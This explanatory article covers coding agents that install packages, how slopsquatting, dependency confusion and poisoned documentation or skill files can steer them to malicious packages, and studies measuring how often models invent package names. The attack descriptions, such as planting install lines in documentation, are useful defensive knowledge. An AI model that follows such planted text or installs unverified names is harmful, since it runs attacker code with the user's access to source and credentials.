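# Coding agents misled by stale, wrong or poisoned documentation and package registries

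## How a coding agent comes to install a package

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and can also run commands on a computer. The programs it writes usually use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. Python programmers get most of their packages from PyPI, and JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from npm. Both are package registries, public services from which anyone can install a package by name. A package that a program needs is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, so one install command can bring in dozens of packages that weren't named in it.

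To install and use a package, a coding agent needs its name, and usually a version and the right function calls. The agent gets these from what the model learned in training or from documentation it fetches during the task. Either source can be out of date or wrong, and attackers can plant text in both.

### From a request to a name

A user might drop a file into a project folder and type "read the tables in this PDF". The user hasn't named a package, but the agent will generally look for a library that already does the job, as a sensible programmer would.

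The agent may choose a package from memory alone. The model's training data included many scripts that read PDFs, and the model writes a similar one. Nesbitt (2025) explains in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that the model predicts likely text, so the package it names may or may not exist. The model does not consult a list of real packages at this point. Its training data also ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

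The alternative is retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's prompt before it answers. The agent might fetch the library's manual, a tutorial or a project's README. It might also load a skill file, a reusable text file of instructions for a kind of task, and one may well exist for PDFs. According to an article from USENIX, the computing systems association, retrieval and agents have made model errors rarer and milder but have not eliminated them.

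The agent can also check the project's own files. Most projects have a manifest, a file that lists the dependencies by name. In JavaScript this is package.json, and in Python it is often pyproject.toml. If the manifest already lists a PDF library, the agent can use that one and avoid most of the problems described below.

Suppose it lists none, and some of the tables are scanned images, so the script also needs an image library. The agent correctly writes a line that imports PIL, but the package to install is Pillow. Pillow began as a fork (an independent continuation) of an older library called PIL, and its developers kept the import name so that existing users could switch easily. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives this example and also attrs, which provides two import packages, attrs and attr. The name a person installs and the name the code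 imports match only by convention. PyPI doesn't enforce a link between them, and several packages may provide the same import name.

An agent that writes the code first and then works out the install command from the import lines is guessing the package names, even when every import line is right. The guide warns against this shortcut because the package that shares the import name may be unintended or malicious.

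### Who may publish under a name

The agent now passes a name to an installer, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer looks up that exact name in the registry and downloads the package registered under it. Whether this is the package the agent intended depends on who registered the name.

Almost anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm. PyPI requires a verified email address and two-factor login. PyPI's *Common questions* gives four main reasons why a name that appears to be free may be unavailable: it clashes with a module in Python's standard library, it is confusingly similar to an existing project, the administrators have prohibited it, or another user has registered it without releasing anything. None of these reasons concerns the package's code. To publish on npm, a user needs an account and either two-factor login or a suitable access token, and then runs one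 command. npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* describes an optional route with an approval step, but the approver is one of the package's own maintainers.

Under the policy in PyPI's *Name Retention*, a developer who has run a well-known project elsewhere for years cannot take its name from someone who registered it on PyPI first, even if the registered project is not notable. PyPI's rules do call for removing malware, but PyPI's *Malware reporting evolved* (2024) describes administrators reviewing submitted reports, and by then the package is already public.

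This openness is deliberate, and the number of new packages would make it hard to review them before publication anyway. PyPI receives more than 900 new projects every day, according to Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*. Finding a package in a registry therefore does not confirm that it is credible, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!*.

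### What arrives, and what it can run

The installer needs a version as well as a package name. The agent can write a version pin, an instruction to install one exact release. The project may also have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed dependency, including transitive ones, and usually a cryptographic hash of each file. Without a pin or a lockfile, the installer typically takes the newest compatible release. Some teams also set a waiting period, or dependency cooldown, so that the installer refuses releases younger than a set age.

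A hash check can confirm that a file is the same as the one recorded earlier, but not that the earlier file was trustworthy. If the agent installs an attacker's package and then writes a lockfile, every colleague who uses that lockfile will get the same package, and it will pass the hash check.

Installing a package can run code on the machine before the PDF script runs. Packages on npm may carry install scripts, commands that run before, during or after installation. Until recently, npm ran these scripts automatically for every package in the dependency tree, so a single compromised transitive dependency could run malicious code. GitHub, which runs npm, called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Since version 12 of the npm tool, which became generally available in July 2026, npm has run dependencies' install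 scripts only if the project allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). The developer approves individual packages, and npm writes the list to package.json.

A prebuilt Python package, called a wheel, runs none of its own code during installation. But *Use “pip install” safely* notes that some packages come only as source. Installing these means building them, which can run arbitrary code. In *Python packaging*, zahlman warns that even telling pip just to download an untrusted source package can trigger a build.

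These protections apply during installation. Malicious code in the body of a package still reaches the machine under npm 12, according to heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues*. After installing the PDF library, an agent will run the script seconds later to check whether it extracts the tables, and importing a package runs that package's code.

### Four ways the agent can be misled

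Outdated knowledge mostly causes errors in which version the model chooses and how it writes calls. Its training data describes the PDF library as it stood before the knowledge cutoff, so the model may pin an old release that has since acquired a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) or call a function that later releases dropped. Occasionally the package name is outdated too. When an owner deletes a project from PyPI, any other user can register the name, so a name that was right in the training data can later belong to a stranger.

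A model may invent a package name, which the research literature calls a "package hallucination", and the agent then looks up that name in the registry. If nobody has registered it, the install fails and wastes a little time. If an attacker has registered it, the agent installs the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues stress that checking the name against the registry's list does not expose the error in this case, because the package now exists.

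Researchers measure how often models invent package names in two ways that are easy to confuse. The mention-level rate is the share of all package names a model gives that are invented. The generation-level rate is the share of all answers that contain at least one invented name. If a model gives ten answers that each name five packages, and one of the fifty names is invented, the mention-level rate is 2% and the generation-level rate is 10%.

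An unintentional error in documentation can mislead an agent at whichever step the faulty passage covers. A tutorial may contain a mistyped install command, describe a release that is three years old, or assume access to a company's private registry without saying so. Retrieval makes these errors matter more, because the model may treat retrieved text in its prompt as evidence and follow it over something it correctly learned in training.

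Planted content can corrupt any step. Poisoned documentation is documentation that someone has written or altered to make a model recommend a harmful package or write unsafe code. An attacker can target the name step by supplying an install line that names a harmful package. To target later steps, the attacker can recommend an old release of the right package, or an unsafe way of calling a good library, which inspecting the package won't reveal. A skill file gives the attacker a more direct route, because the agent loads it as instructions.

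An error can spread from one of the four to another. If a model invents a package name and a developer copies it into a README, the model's error becomes a documentation error, which another agent may later retrieve.

### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting

Attackers exploited confusion over package names long before agents began installing packages. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name very close to that of a popular package, hoping that someone who knows the right name will mistype it.

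Dependency confusion can lead an agent to install a malicious package even when it requests the correct name. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry and configure their installers to check a public one too. If an attacker publishes a package on the public registry under the internal name, with a very high version number, some configurations prefer the public copy because it looks newer. The security researcher Alex Birsan described this in February 2021, after using it to get into more than 35 major companies, including Apple and Microsoft. By Nesbitt's account, he earned over $130,000 in bug bounties for the work. One remedy is to include the owner in the package name. On npm, plain names share one global namespace, but npm's *About public packages* states that scoped names, which begin with an @ sign and the owner's name, are reserved for that user or organisation.

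Slopsquatting is registering a package name that a model has invented, so that people or agents who follow the model install the attacker's package. It does not require a typing error or an existing internal package. In *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, Gooding (2025) says that typosquatting relies on the user's mistake, while slopsquatting relies on the AI's. PyPI's similarity rule guards against names close to an existing project's, so it may not catch an invented name that resembles nothing on the registry.

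Nesbitt, who created the package-data service Ecosyste.ms, traces the word "slopsquatting" (from "slop", slang for careless AI output) to a conversation in April 2025 with Seth Larson, the Security Developer-in-Residence at the Python Software Foundation, which provides PyPI. They were discussing registries' logs of requests for packages that do not exist. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested this one, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Gooding's article of April 8 credits both. Four days later, Willison (2025) quoted the post, which called the attack "the AI brother of typosquatting". The researcher Bar Lanyado had documented the idea in 2023, before it had this name.

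Nesbitt also argues that slopsquatting and dependency confusion could merge. Training data includes leaked company code, so a name that looks invented when checked against the public registry may belong to a company's real internal package, and a model might suggest it to that company's own developers. He calls this speculative and knew of no case when he wrote in December 2025.

### When no person reads the command first

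In Spracklen and colleagues' account of the attack, the victim is a person who trusts the model's answer and installs what it recommends without checking. People did only limited checking before, too. In user research published by pip, 134 of 164 participants (82%) said they rarely or never audited a package's code before installing it. Some assumed that pip or PyPI would protect them. But many stuck to packages that had been around for years, had plenty of users and came from maintainers they had heard of, so an unfamiliar name would at least have stood out.

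When an agent runs the install command itself, the user has no chance to notice a wrong package name first, because the name goes straight from the model to the installer. If the lookup fails, the agent can try another name from the model's same unreliable memory. The command also runs with whatever access the user has given the agent, which may include access to source code and passwords.

Requiring approval for each command gives the user a chance to check it before it runs, but users often miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier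 prompts. A second model that reviews commands automatically blocked 89% of the same commands. From August 2026, this automated check replaced human approval as the default on most Anthropic plans.

The test came from the company selling the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The 89% also may not apply to package installation, because the swapped-in commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an install command with a plausible wrong name looks like any other install command. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists installing dependencies declared in a project's lockfiles or manifests among the actions the check allows by default. That is reasonable when a person wrote the manifest, but an agent can edit it too, and the rule as summarised there does not distinguish existing entries from ones the agent has just added. The same documentation includes a rule against something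 close to dependency confusion: once the check is configured with an internal registry, it blocks installs that bypass that registry for a public one.

OpenAI's Codex puts more weight on limiting what a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version installs the specified dependencies during a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access. This prevents improvised installs during the session, provided somebody has reviewed the list of dependencies beforehand. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users who enable access can restrict it to a preset list of domains for common dependencies. Such a list limits which registries the agent can reach, but not which packages it requests from them.

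People seem to read an agent's plan more carefully than its later permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. A plan that lists the packages the agent will install would show users an unfamiliar PDF library before any command runs, while they are still reading carefully.

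## Measuring how often models invent package names

Published estimates of how often models invent package names range from a few percent to more than 90%. Some of this variation reflects differences between the models, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted and how they asked the question. Recent models from the major developers are near the bottom of the range. When they answer without tools, 3.6% to 5% of the package names they give do not exist.

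### Two rates from the same answers

Written as formulas, the mention-level and generation-level rates divide by different totals:

mention-level rate = invented package names ÷ all package names given

generation-level rate = answers with at least one invented name ÷ all answers

The mention-level rate counts a name every time it appears. In the earlier example of ten answers naming five packages each, the generation-level rate was higher. With real prompts it can be lower, because many answers name no packages. Those answers count toward the total in the generation-level rate but don't affect the mention-level rate.

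*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, by the independent researcher Churilov (2026), reports both rates for five models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 39,969 answers containing 1,098 invented package mentions. These were 3.63% of all its package mentions, which implies a total of about 30,000, fewer than one per answer. Its generation-level rate was 2.34%, meaning that about 935 answers contained at least one invented name.

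Refusals also lower the generation-level rate, because a refused prompt can't produce an invented name but still counts as an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the prompts and had the lowest generation-level rate of the five models, at 2.15%. Excluding refusals raises its rate to 2.15% ÷ (1 − 0.3151), or about 3.14%, which puts it in the middle. Its mention-level rate of 5.02% was the highest, so someone who chose a model on the generation-level rate alone would pick the one whose package names are least reliable.

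Churilov counts any answer without usable code as a refusal, even a bare "none", so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model objected to the request.

### The 2024 baseline

Most later work builds on the study by Spracklen and colleagues, which won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security 2025. They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, all on Python and 14 also on JavaScript. They gave each model 19,200 prompts per language, which produced 576,000 code samples. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow. The rest were coding tasks that a language model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages, so that they would cover most uses of packages.

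The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) were missing from the lists of PyPI and npm packages that the team had downloaded in January 2024. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), averaged 5.2%, and the 13 open models averaged 21.7%. The open models supplied more than four-fifths of all the names, so the 19.7% mostly describes them. They were also small by current standards, and the team ran them in compressed form, as a hobbyist would, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often a commercial coding agent invents package names today.

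In Python, the share of package names that were invented ranged widely between models, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for CodeLlama 7B. The average was higher in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%). Of the 76,489 distinct invented Python names, 6,705 (8.7%) existed on npm, the JavaScript registry. They still count as invented because pip would look for them on PyPI.

Spracklen and colleagues then varied the settings for four of the models, testing only Python. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. Between 0 and 1, where most products run, it changed the OpenAI models' rates of invented package names only slightly. Above 1 the rates rose steeply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum of 2. The open models could be set even higher, and at those temperatures they invented more names than they got right.

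Although randomness in word choice raises the rates of invented package names, barring the model from unlikely words did not lower them. When the team tightened three settings that do this, the rates rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. An invented name is often the continuation with the highest probability, so removing unlikely ones does not exclude it.

In Python, all 16 models invented names more often for questions and packages that were popular in 2023 than for older ones, by about 10% on average. Spracklen and colleagues partly attribute this to the models' knowledge cutoffs. Churilov ran the same prompts on much newer models and still found a gap. On the Stack Overflow questions, the models invented 3.10% of names for the 2023 set and 2.28% for the older set. On the tasks written from package descriptions, they invented 5.44% and 4.79%. Topics from 2023 were no longer new to these models,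 so the cutoff can't fully explain the gap. The rest is probably because people have written less about the newer packages.

Only 133 of the invented Python names (0.17%) belonged to packages that had been on PyPI before 2023 and had since disappeared, so former packages account for almost none of the invented names.

### The latest measurement

Churilov ran the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He collected 199,840 answers in April 2026 and published the fourth and current version of the results in November. The table gives his rates in percent. The column for non-refused answers is calculated from his figures, using the same division as above.

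| Model | Prompts refused | Invented, share of mentions | Invented, share of all answers | Invented, share of non-refused answers | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 2.37 | 4.38 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 3.39 | 5.13 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 4.77 | 3.39 | 3.69 | 5.64 | 2.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 2.71 | 5.51 | 2.93 |
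| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51 | 5.02 | 2.15 | 3.14 | 5.95 | 2.67 |

The differences between the last three models' mention-level rates are not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 does better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Spracklen and colleagues had found that smaller models in a family did worse. Churilov first attributed this to Haiku having extra reasoning time, but later found that his code had never enabled it. He now offers no explanation.

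He checked each doubtful name against the live registries on 7 and 8 November 2026, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two separate methods each time. A name counts as invented only if every check found it missing or if somebody registered it after the model had given it. Otherwise, an attacker could remove a model's error from the statistics by registering the name. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may already have contained such registrations, which would make their rates too low.

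The test has three limitations. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates of invented names. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money. DeepSeek's service doesn't let users lock the model version, so some answers may have come from a successor of V3.2.

### Counting errors

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported that models invented package names in 4.62–6.10% of mentions. Those rates still circulate, but they were about a fifth too high for every model. His recount for Claude Haiku 4.5 shows where the excess came from.

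The earlier versions counted 1,394 mentions of invented packages for that model, but 189 of these were import names of real packages. A package's import name can differ from its package name, as with Pillow, which is imported as PIL. The code was right, and the method wrongly counted these import names as invented package names. Removing them leaves 1,205.

Another 51 names belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them, leaving 1,154. The earlier versions had relied on the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues published with their data, and those lists were older than the test. A further 44 names were strings that no registry would accept, for instance because they contained a space, so they pose no risk of slopsquatting. Removing them leaves 1,110. For 11 more, the checks could not settle whether the package had existed at the time. The last one was a spelling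 variant of a real package, leaving 1,098.

Removing those 189 mentions was right, because a correct import line is not an invention. But the corrected rate does not measure the risk to an agent that turns import lines into install commands. Churilov kept any name that appeared at least once in an install command, since the installer would have requested that exact name.

Some errors probably remain, with some raising the count of invented names and others lowering it. Churilov used a published table of about 1,157 common import names to recognise them, so rarer import names that differ from their package names still count as inventions. But his program read only the first package in each pip command, and it skipped requirements files and the commands of newer installers such as uv and pnpm. Agents often record dependencies in files, so the program would miss many of the names they write.

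Errors distort counts of distinct names more easily than they distort the rates, because a code fragment mistaken for a package name just once adds as much to the count as an invented package that appears a hundred times. The earlier versions had 3,445 candidates across all five models, and 2,282 remained after the recount. Nearly 700 of the discarded candidates were such fragments, including file paths and template placeholders.

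*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that real modules get counted as invented packages. Python comes with a standard library of modules, such as os, math and json, that need no installation. These modules are not on PyPI, so a test that only looks names up there will report them as invented. The team asked eight small open models to list useful packages for 4,000 tasks in four languages. In Python, the models appeared to invent 32.3% of the names, but the rate fell to 24.7% once the researchers counted standard library modules as real. The gap between the two rates was largest, at 9.4 percentage points, when the researchers had the models review and revise their own lists.

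Churilov looked for the same error and found none among his candidates, so his rates need no correction. The older baseline from Spracklen and colleagues may need one. They asked models which packages a piece of code required, and they describe their test as a simple comparison with the registries' lists of names. A model could easily answer "json", which is a module in Python's standard library. The 9.4-point figure comes from different models, so it can't be subtracted from their Python rates. It is larger than the whole Python rate of any OpenAI model they tested.

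Djire and colleagues also report a "macro" rate, which is the share of invented names for each prompt, averaged across prompts. It is easy to confuse with the generation-level rate. An answer with one invented name out of ten counts as 10% in the macro rate, but as a whole answer in the generation-level rate. The macro rate differs most from the invented share of all names when a model sometimes produces very long lists. For the smallest Qwen model on Rust tasks, 63.1% of all names were invented, but the macro rate was 39.8%.

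Other papers count a wider range of errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses "library hallucination" for nonexistent libraries, invented functions and parameters, and data of the wrong type. A rate that combines all of these is weak evidence of what an agent might install.

### How the question changes the rate

Spracklen and colleagues collected package names in three ways. They read the install commands in each answer, but only 7% of the answers had any. They also gave each piece of code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. Finally, they showed the model the original task again and asked which packages would be useful. Most of their names therefore came from asking a model to list packages. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, 1,381 of the 76,313 names came from install commands. Churilov did not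 ask for lists and read only the install commands and import lines in the models' answers.

Asking a model to name packages can greatly raise the share that are invented. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) put 104,782 coding questions to four models in several wordings. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was given only the question, 8.36% of its Python packages were invented. When the prompt told it to provide a package along with the code, the figure rose to 37.09% on the same questions. Many programming questions need no package, and a model told to name one anyway seems to make one up.

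Li and Gao found a much higher rate for Llama 3.1 8B in PHP, 74.4%, largely because of PHP's naming format. A full package name consists of a vendor and a package, but models often gave only one of the two, and Li and Gao counted these incomplete names as nonexistent. Such names wouldn't install, but omitting part of a name is a different failure from making up a library.

Different methods can produce very different rates of invented package names for the same models. Bar Lanyado's early tests found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05%.

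Asking models to list packages probably explains why the two large studies got opposite results. Churilov found more invented names on the tasks written from package descriptions than on the Stack Overflow questions, for every model. He suggests that artificial prompts differ from what the models saw in training. Yet in the detailed results from Spracklen and colleagues, who used the same prompts, the Stack Overflow questions did worse in 29 of 30 tests. Stack Overflow questions are often about the language itself, and a good answer to those uses no package. Researchers who read only the answer then find no names to count, but if they insist on a list of packages, the model will give names, some of them invented.

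Churilov's test is closer to what coding agents usually do, which is write code and install the packages that code needs. But users also ask agents which library to use, and the higher rates are the relevant ones for that question.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the commercial models of 2024. The best evidence for this is that Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63% almost matches GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But the Haiku figure covers both Python and JavaScript, while the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python. When each language is compared separately, Haiku is worse in Python (4.38% against 3.59%) and better in JavaScript (2.04% against 4.00%).

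The install commands in the older data make a somewhat fairer comparison, because nobody asked the models for them. In those commands, the three OpenAI models of 2024 invented 3.77% to 5.63% of Python package names and 5.94% to 21% of JavaScript names. The 2026 models invented 4.38% to 5.95% in Python and 1.67% to 2.93% in JavaScript. So the rate seems to have fallen a good deal for JavaScript and hardly at all for Python. The evidence is still loose, because the 2026 figures include import lines and the 21% is based on only 319 names.

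It's also unclear whether Python has really become the harder language. Churilov found that all five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, and suggests that Python's less regular naming gives models more ways to form a plausible wrong name. But *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, January 2025) had already found Python worse with models from the earlier period. The study tested 11 models and took package names from import lines. On average, 23.14% of the Python answers and 14.73% of the JavaScript answers contained an invented package.

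Models did worse in Python in both studies that read import lines, but worse in JavaScript in the study that mostly asked for lists. Part of this reversal may come from the method, because Python's import names often differ from its package names and a table of common exceptions won't catch every case. The install commands suggest that method isn't the whole explanation, since the older OpenAI models did worse in JavaScript there too. Among the small models that Djire and colleagues tested in 2026, three did worse in Python, four did worse in JavaScript, and one did equally well in both.

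In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna and colleagues also use their own definition of an invented package, which includes real packages registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. The reasoning is sound, since a model can't have learned of such a package in training and must have guessed the name, but this definition gives higher rates than a plain registry lookup would.

Churilov also compares open models across the years and says their disadvantage has disappeared. His evidence is a single model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. Small open models still do badly. Djire and colleagues tested eight with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the rates ranged from 16.1% to 47.9% across the four languages. Those models had to produce lists, which may well have inflated the figures. Even so, someone who runs a small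 model on a laptop shouldn't rely on the 3.6–5% range, and Churilov limits his finding to the leading models.

### Rust

Packages for the programming language Rust are called crates, and their registry is crates.io. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 coding tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. The code referred to crates 48,494 times, and 22.23% of those references were to crates that don't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest, at 26.90%.

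These figures measure a milder problem than the Python ones. A Rust program can mention a crate without causing a download, because Rust's package tool, Cargo, fetches only what the project's manifest lists. Zheng and colleagues examined code rather than manifests, and they say that an invented reference is not direct evidence of an unsafe install. The reference becomes dangerous when an agent tries to fix the resulting error by adding the name to the manifest.

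Nearly half of the invented crates (45.47%) were real modules that the model treated as separate packages. Modules are named sections inside the standard library or another crate. If that share holds for the main test, about 12% of the references were to something wholly made up. The true figure may be lower, because the extraction program may have misread some of the code. Five of the ten most frequent invented names look like ordinary Rust types with a stray letter in front.

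Some patterns from Python did not carry over to Rust. Temperature had no significant effect between 0 and 2. Model size made no difference either, with rates for the Qwen2.5-Coder models staying close to 20% from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The open models averaged 20.79%, slightly better than the commercial models at 23.34%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little Rust for extra size to help.

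Djire and colleagues got a very different result for Rust. Their Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 63.1% of the crates it listed, and the version with 3 billion invented 33.7%. Zheng and colleagues used slightly different versions of the models, specialised for code. Djire and colleagues also had their models list packages instead of writing programs, which again appears to raise the rate, most of all in the weakest models.

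### What the test prompts leave out

The two largest studies of Python and JavaScript use the same set of cleanly written prompts, but real requests contain mistakes and odd conditions. *Library Hallucinations in LLMs* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how developers actually phrase requests. It found that small typos, and conditions about when a library was released, can lead a model to confidently present a nonexistent library. A user who misspells a library's name or asks for one released this year may therefore face a higher risk than the average rates suggest.

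Other researchers deliberately search for the prompts most likely to make models invent package names. Zheng and colleagues describe HFuzzer, a tool by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that generates varied coding tasks to find ones that make a model invent Python packages. It found more distinct invented names than an earlier tool of the same kind. Djire and colleagues put made-up package names in the prompts, and between 80.9% and 95.2% of the Ruby packages the models then named did not exist. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their success rates don't measure how often models invent packages in response to ordinary requests.

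The larger gap is that none of these studies measures a coding agent that can search the web or a registry before it chooses a package. Churilov explicitly excludes such agents and notes that retrieval could eliminate the problem. The studies also do not cover any model released after April 2026.

Even without search, a rate per answer is hard to convert into a rate per project. If an agent wrote 20 independent answers at Claude Haiku 4.5's generation-level rate of 2.34%, the chance of at least one invented name would be about 38%. The real chance is probably lower, because work on one project keeps returning to the same few libraries and so the answers are not independent. Unlike a model in a single-answer test, an agent can also correct itself when an install fails, but this helps only while the invented name is unregistered.

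## Judging how often invented names are exploited

Recent models give an invented package name in roughly 2% to 3% of their answers, but the name does no damage unless someone has registered it with malware. By November 2026, people had registered about 1% of the names that the five models Churilov tested had invented in April. He could confirm malware in only one of those packages.

### Which names are useful to an attacker

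Registering an invented name only helps an attacker if a model later suggests that name to someone. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% came back in none. The team repeated each prompt word for word, but real users phrase the same request in many ways, so even the names that came back every time may recur less reliably in practice.

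An invented name is also more useful to an attacker if several models produce it. This was uncommon in 2024, when 81% of the 205,474 distinct names in the study came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his 2026 models invent, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They make up less than 5% of his 2,282 distinct names but 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. Each came up about 26 times on average in his test, compared with fewer than twice for each of the other names.

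The names that different models invent overlap only moderately. On average, 22% of the names that at least one model in a pair invented came from both. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, at 34%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared just 18%, although the same company trained both.

Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models invent the same wrong name. The models learn from much the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name. They also extend naming conventions too far. For example, programmers who use the JavaScript framework Ember import modules under names such as @ember/service. These modules come only inside Ember's main package, but the models try to install them separately. Outsiders can't exploit this error because the Ember organisation owns the @ember scope, and registry rules block some of the other shared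 names too. If a shared name is still available, an attacker who registers it could reach users of all four companies' models, and better training at one company would protect only its own users.

More than half of the shared names (54 of 104) differ by a single character from the name of an existing package, so an attacker who registers one could be slopsquatting or typosquatting. Even if the attacker meant only to exploit human typing errors, the models would still send victims to the package.

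### A list of names made public by mistake

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. The next day he accidentally put the same list in his public code repository. It stayed there, and in an open archive, until 7 November. He had never published the other names he collected, so he could test whether publication attracts registrations.

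Churilov wrote down the groups, the outcome and the main test before he checked any registry. This stops a researcher from picking a convenient comparison afterwards, although the only proof of the timing is his own commit history. He logged 20 later changes to the plan, 19 of which he made before seeing any results by group. The last records a safety check on one package.

The published group was the 104 shared names. Thirteen had also appeared in earlier versions of his paper, and the other 91 only in the exposed list. The unpublished group was the remaining 2,178 names. Most of these are much rarer than the shared names, which could affect their appeal to attackers, so the main test used only the 128 that exactly four of the five models had invented. It also matched names by length and frequency, which left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

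Publishing the invented names had no detectable effect on whether people registered them. People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5, p = 0.50). Across all the names, people had registered 1 of the 104 published ones (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%), or 25 of 2,282 in about six months.

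The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of publishing the names. With groups this small, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1% to about 10.5%. The interval in the main test rules out an increase of more than 2.5 points, but that limit depends heavily on the two registrations in the unpublished group. The comparison of all 2,282 names allows an increase of up to 4.2 points, which would be nearly five times the ordinary rate. It's also unclear whether any attacker saw the list. People downloaded the archive 20 times, and one outsider copied the repository. The result is decent evidence that an obscure list didn't start a rush to register the names, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if a widely read site published them.

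Only one of the 25 registered names is known to have received malware. It was an unpublished name, and npm removed the package. Someone registered another unpublished name and described the package as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the packages under the other 22 unpublished names. The one registered name from the published group had appeared in his paper, and its package holds a manifest and no code. Researchers and defenders sometimes reserve names to keep attackers out, so the 1% rate includes registrations by anyone for any reason. Among the unpublished names, the median delay before registration was 89 days, and the shortest was 13.

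At least 23 other names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware that the registries removed before the test. All 13 npm names now lead to harmless placeholders that npm controls. Attackers sometimes use the same names that models suggest, but this doesn't show that they got the names from a model. Some may have been ordinary typosquats.

### An estimate of exposure

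These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an agent would install a package that someone had registered under an invented name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave at least one invented name in 2.75% of its answers, so:

10,000 answers × 2.75% = 275 answers with an invented name

275 × (25 ÷ 2,282) ≈ 3 answers with a name that someone registered within six months

The estimate depends on these assumptions:

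| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent invents names as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without tools, on similar requests | An agent that searches the registry or documentation first may invent far fewer |
| The agent installs every name it gives, including names in import lines, and checks nothing | Any effective check lowers the result |
| Each of the 275 answers contains one invented name | Sonnet averaged about 1.3, which raises the result to almost 4 |
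| Models give all invented names equally often | The result depends on which names people register, because the 104 shared names come up far more often |
| Sonnet's invented names attract registrations at the same rate as the whole set from five models | The result could move either way |
| All 25 registrations exist when the agent asks, and no more follow | The result is lower early in the six months and higher after them |
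| No attacker had registered an invented name before the test | The result is too low, because Churilov counted any package that already existed as real |

The assumption that every name comes up equally often is false, but a rough correction changes the result little. Of the 25 registered names, one was in the shared set and 24 were not. If each came up as often as the average for its group, the five models together would give a registered name about 3.3 times per 10,000 answers. That rate could rise quickly if attackers registered more of the shared names.

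Counting only the one package confirmed as malicious, an estimated 1 answer in about 83,000 would involve malware. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious as well, the estimate would be nearly 3 in 10,000. The true figure is probably much closer to the low end, but nobody has inspected those packages.

An average also hides how unevenly the risk is spread across teams. Most teams would never make a request that leads an agent to invent a name someone has registered, but a team whose routine request does so could encounter that name every day, because many of these errors recur on every run.

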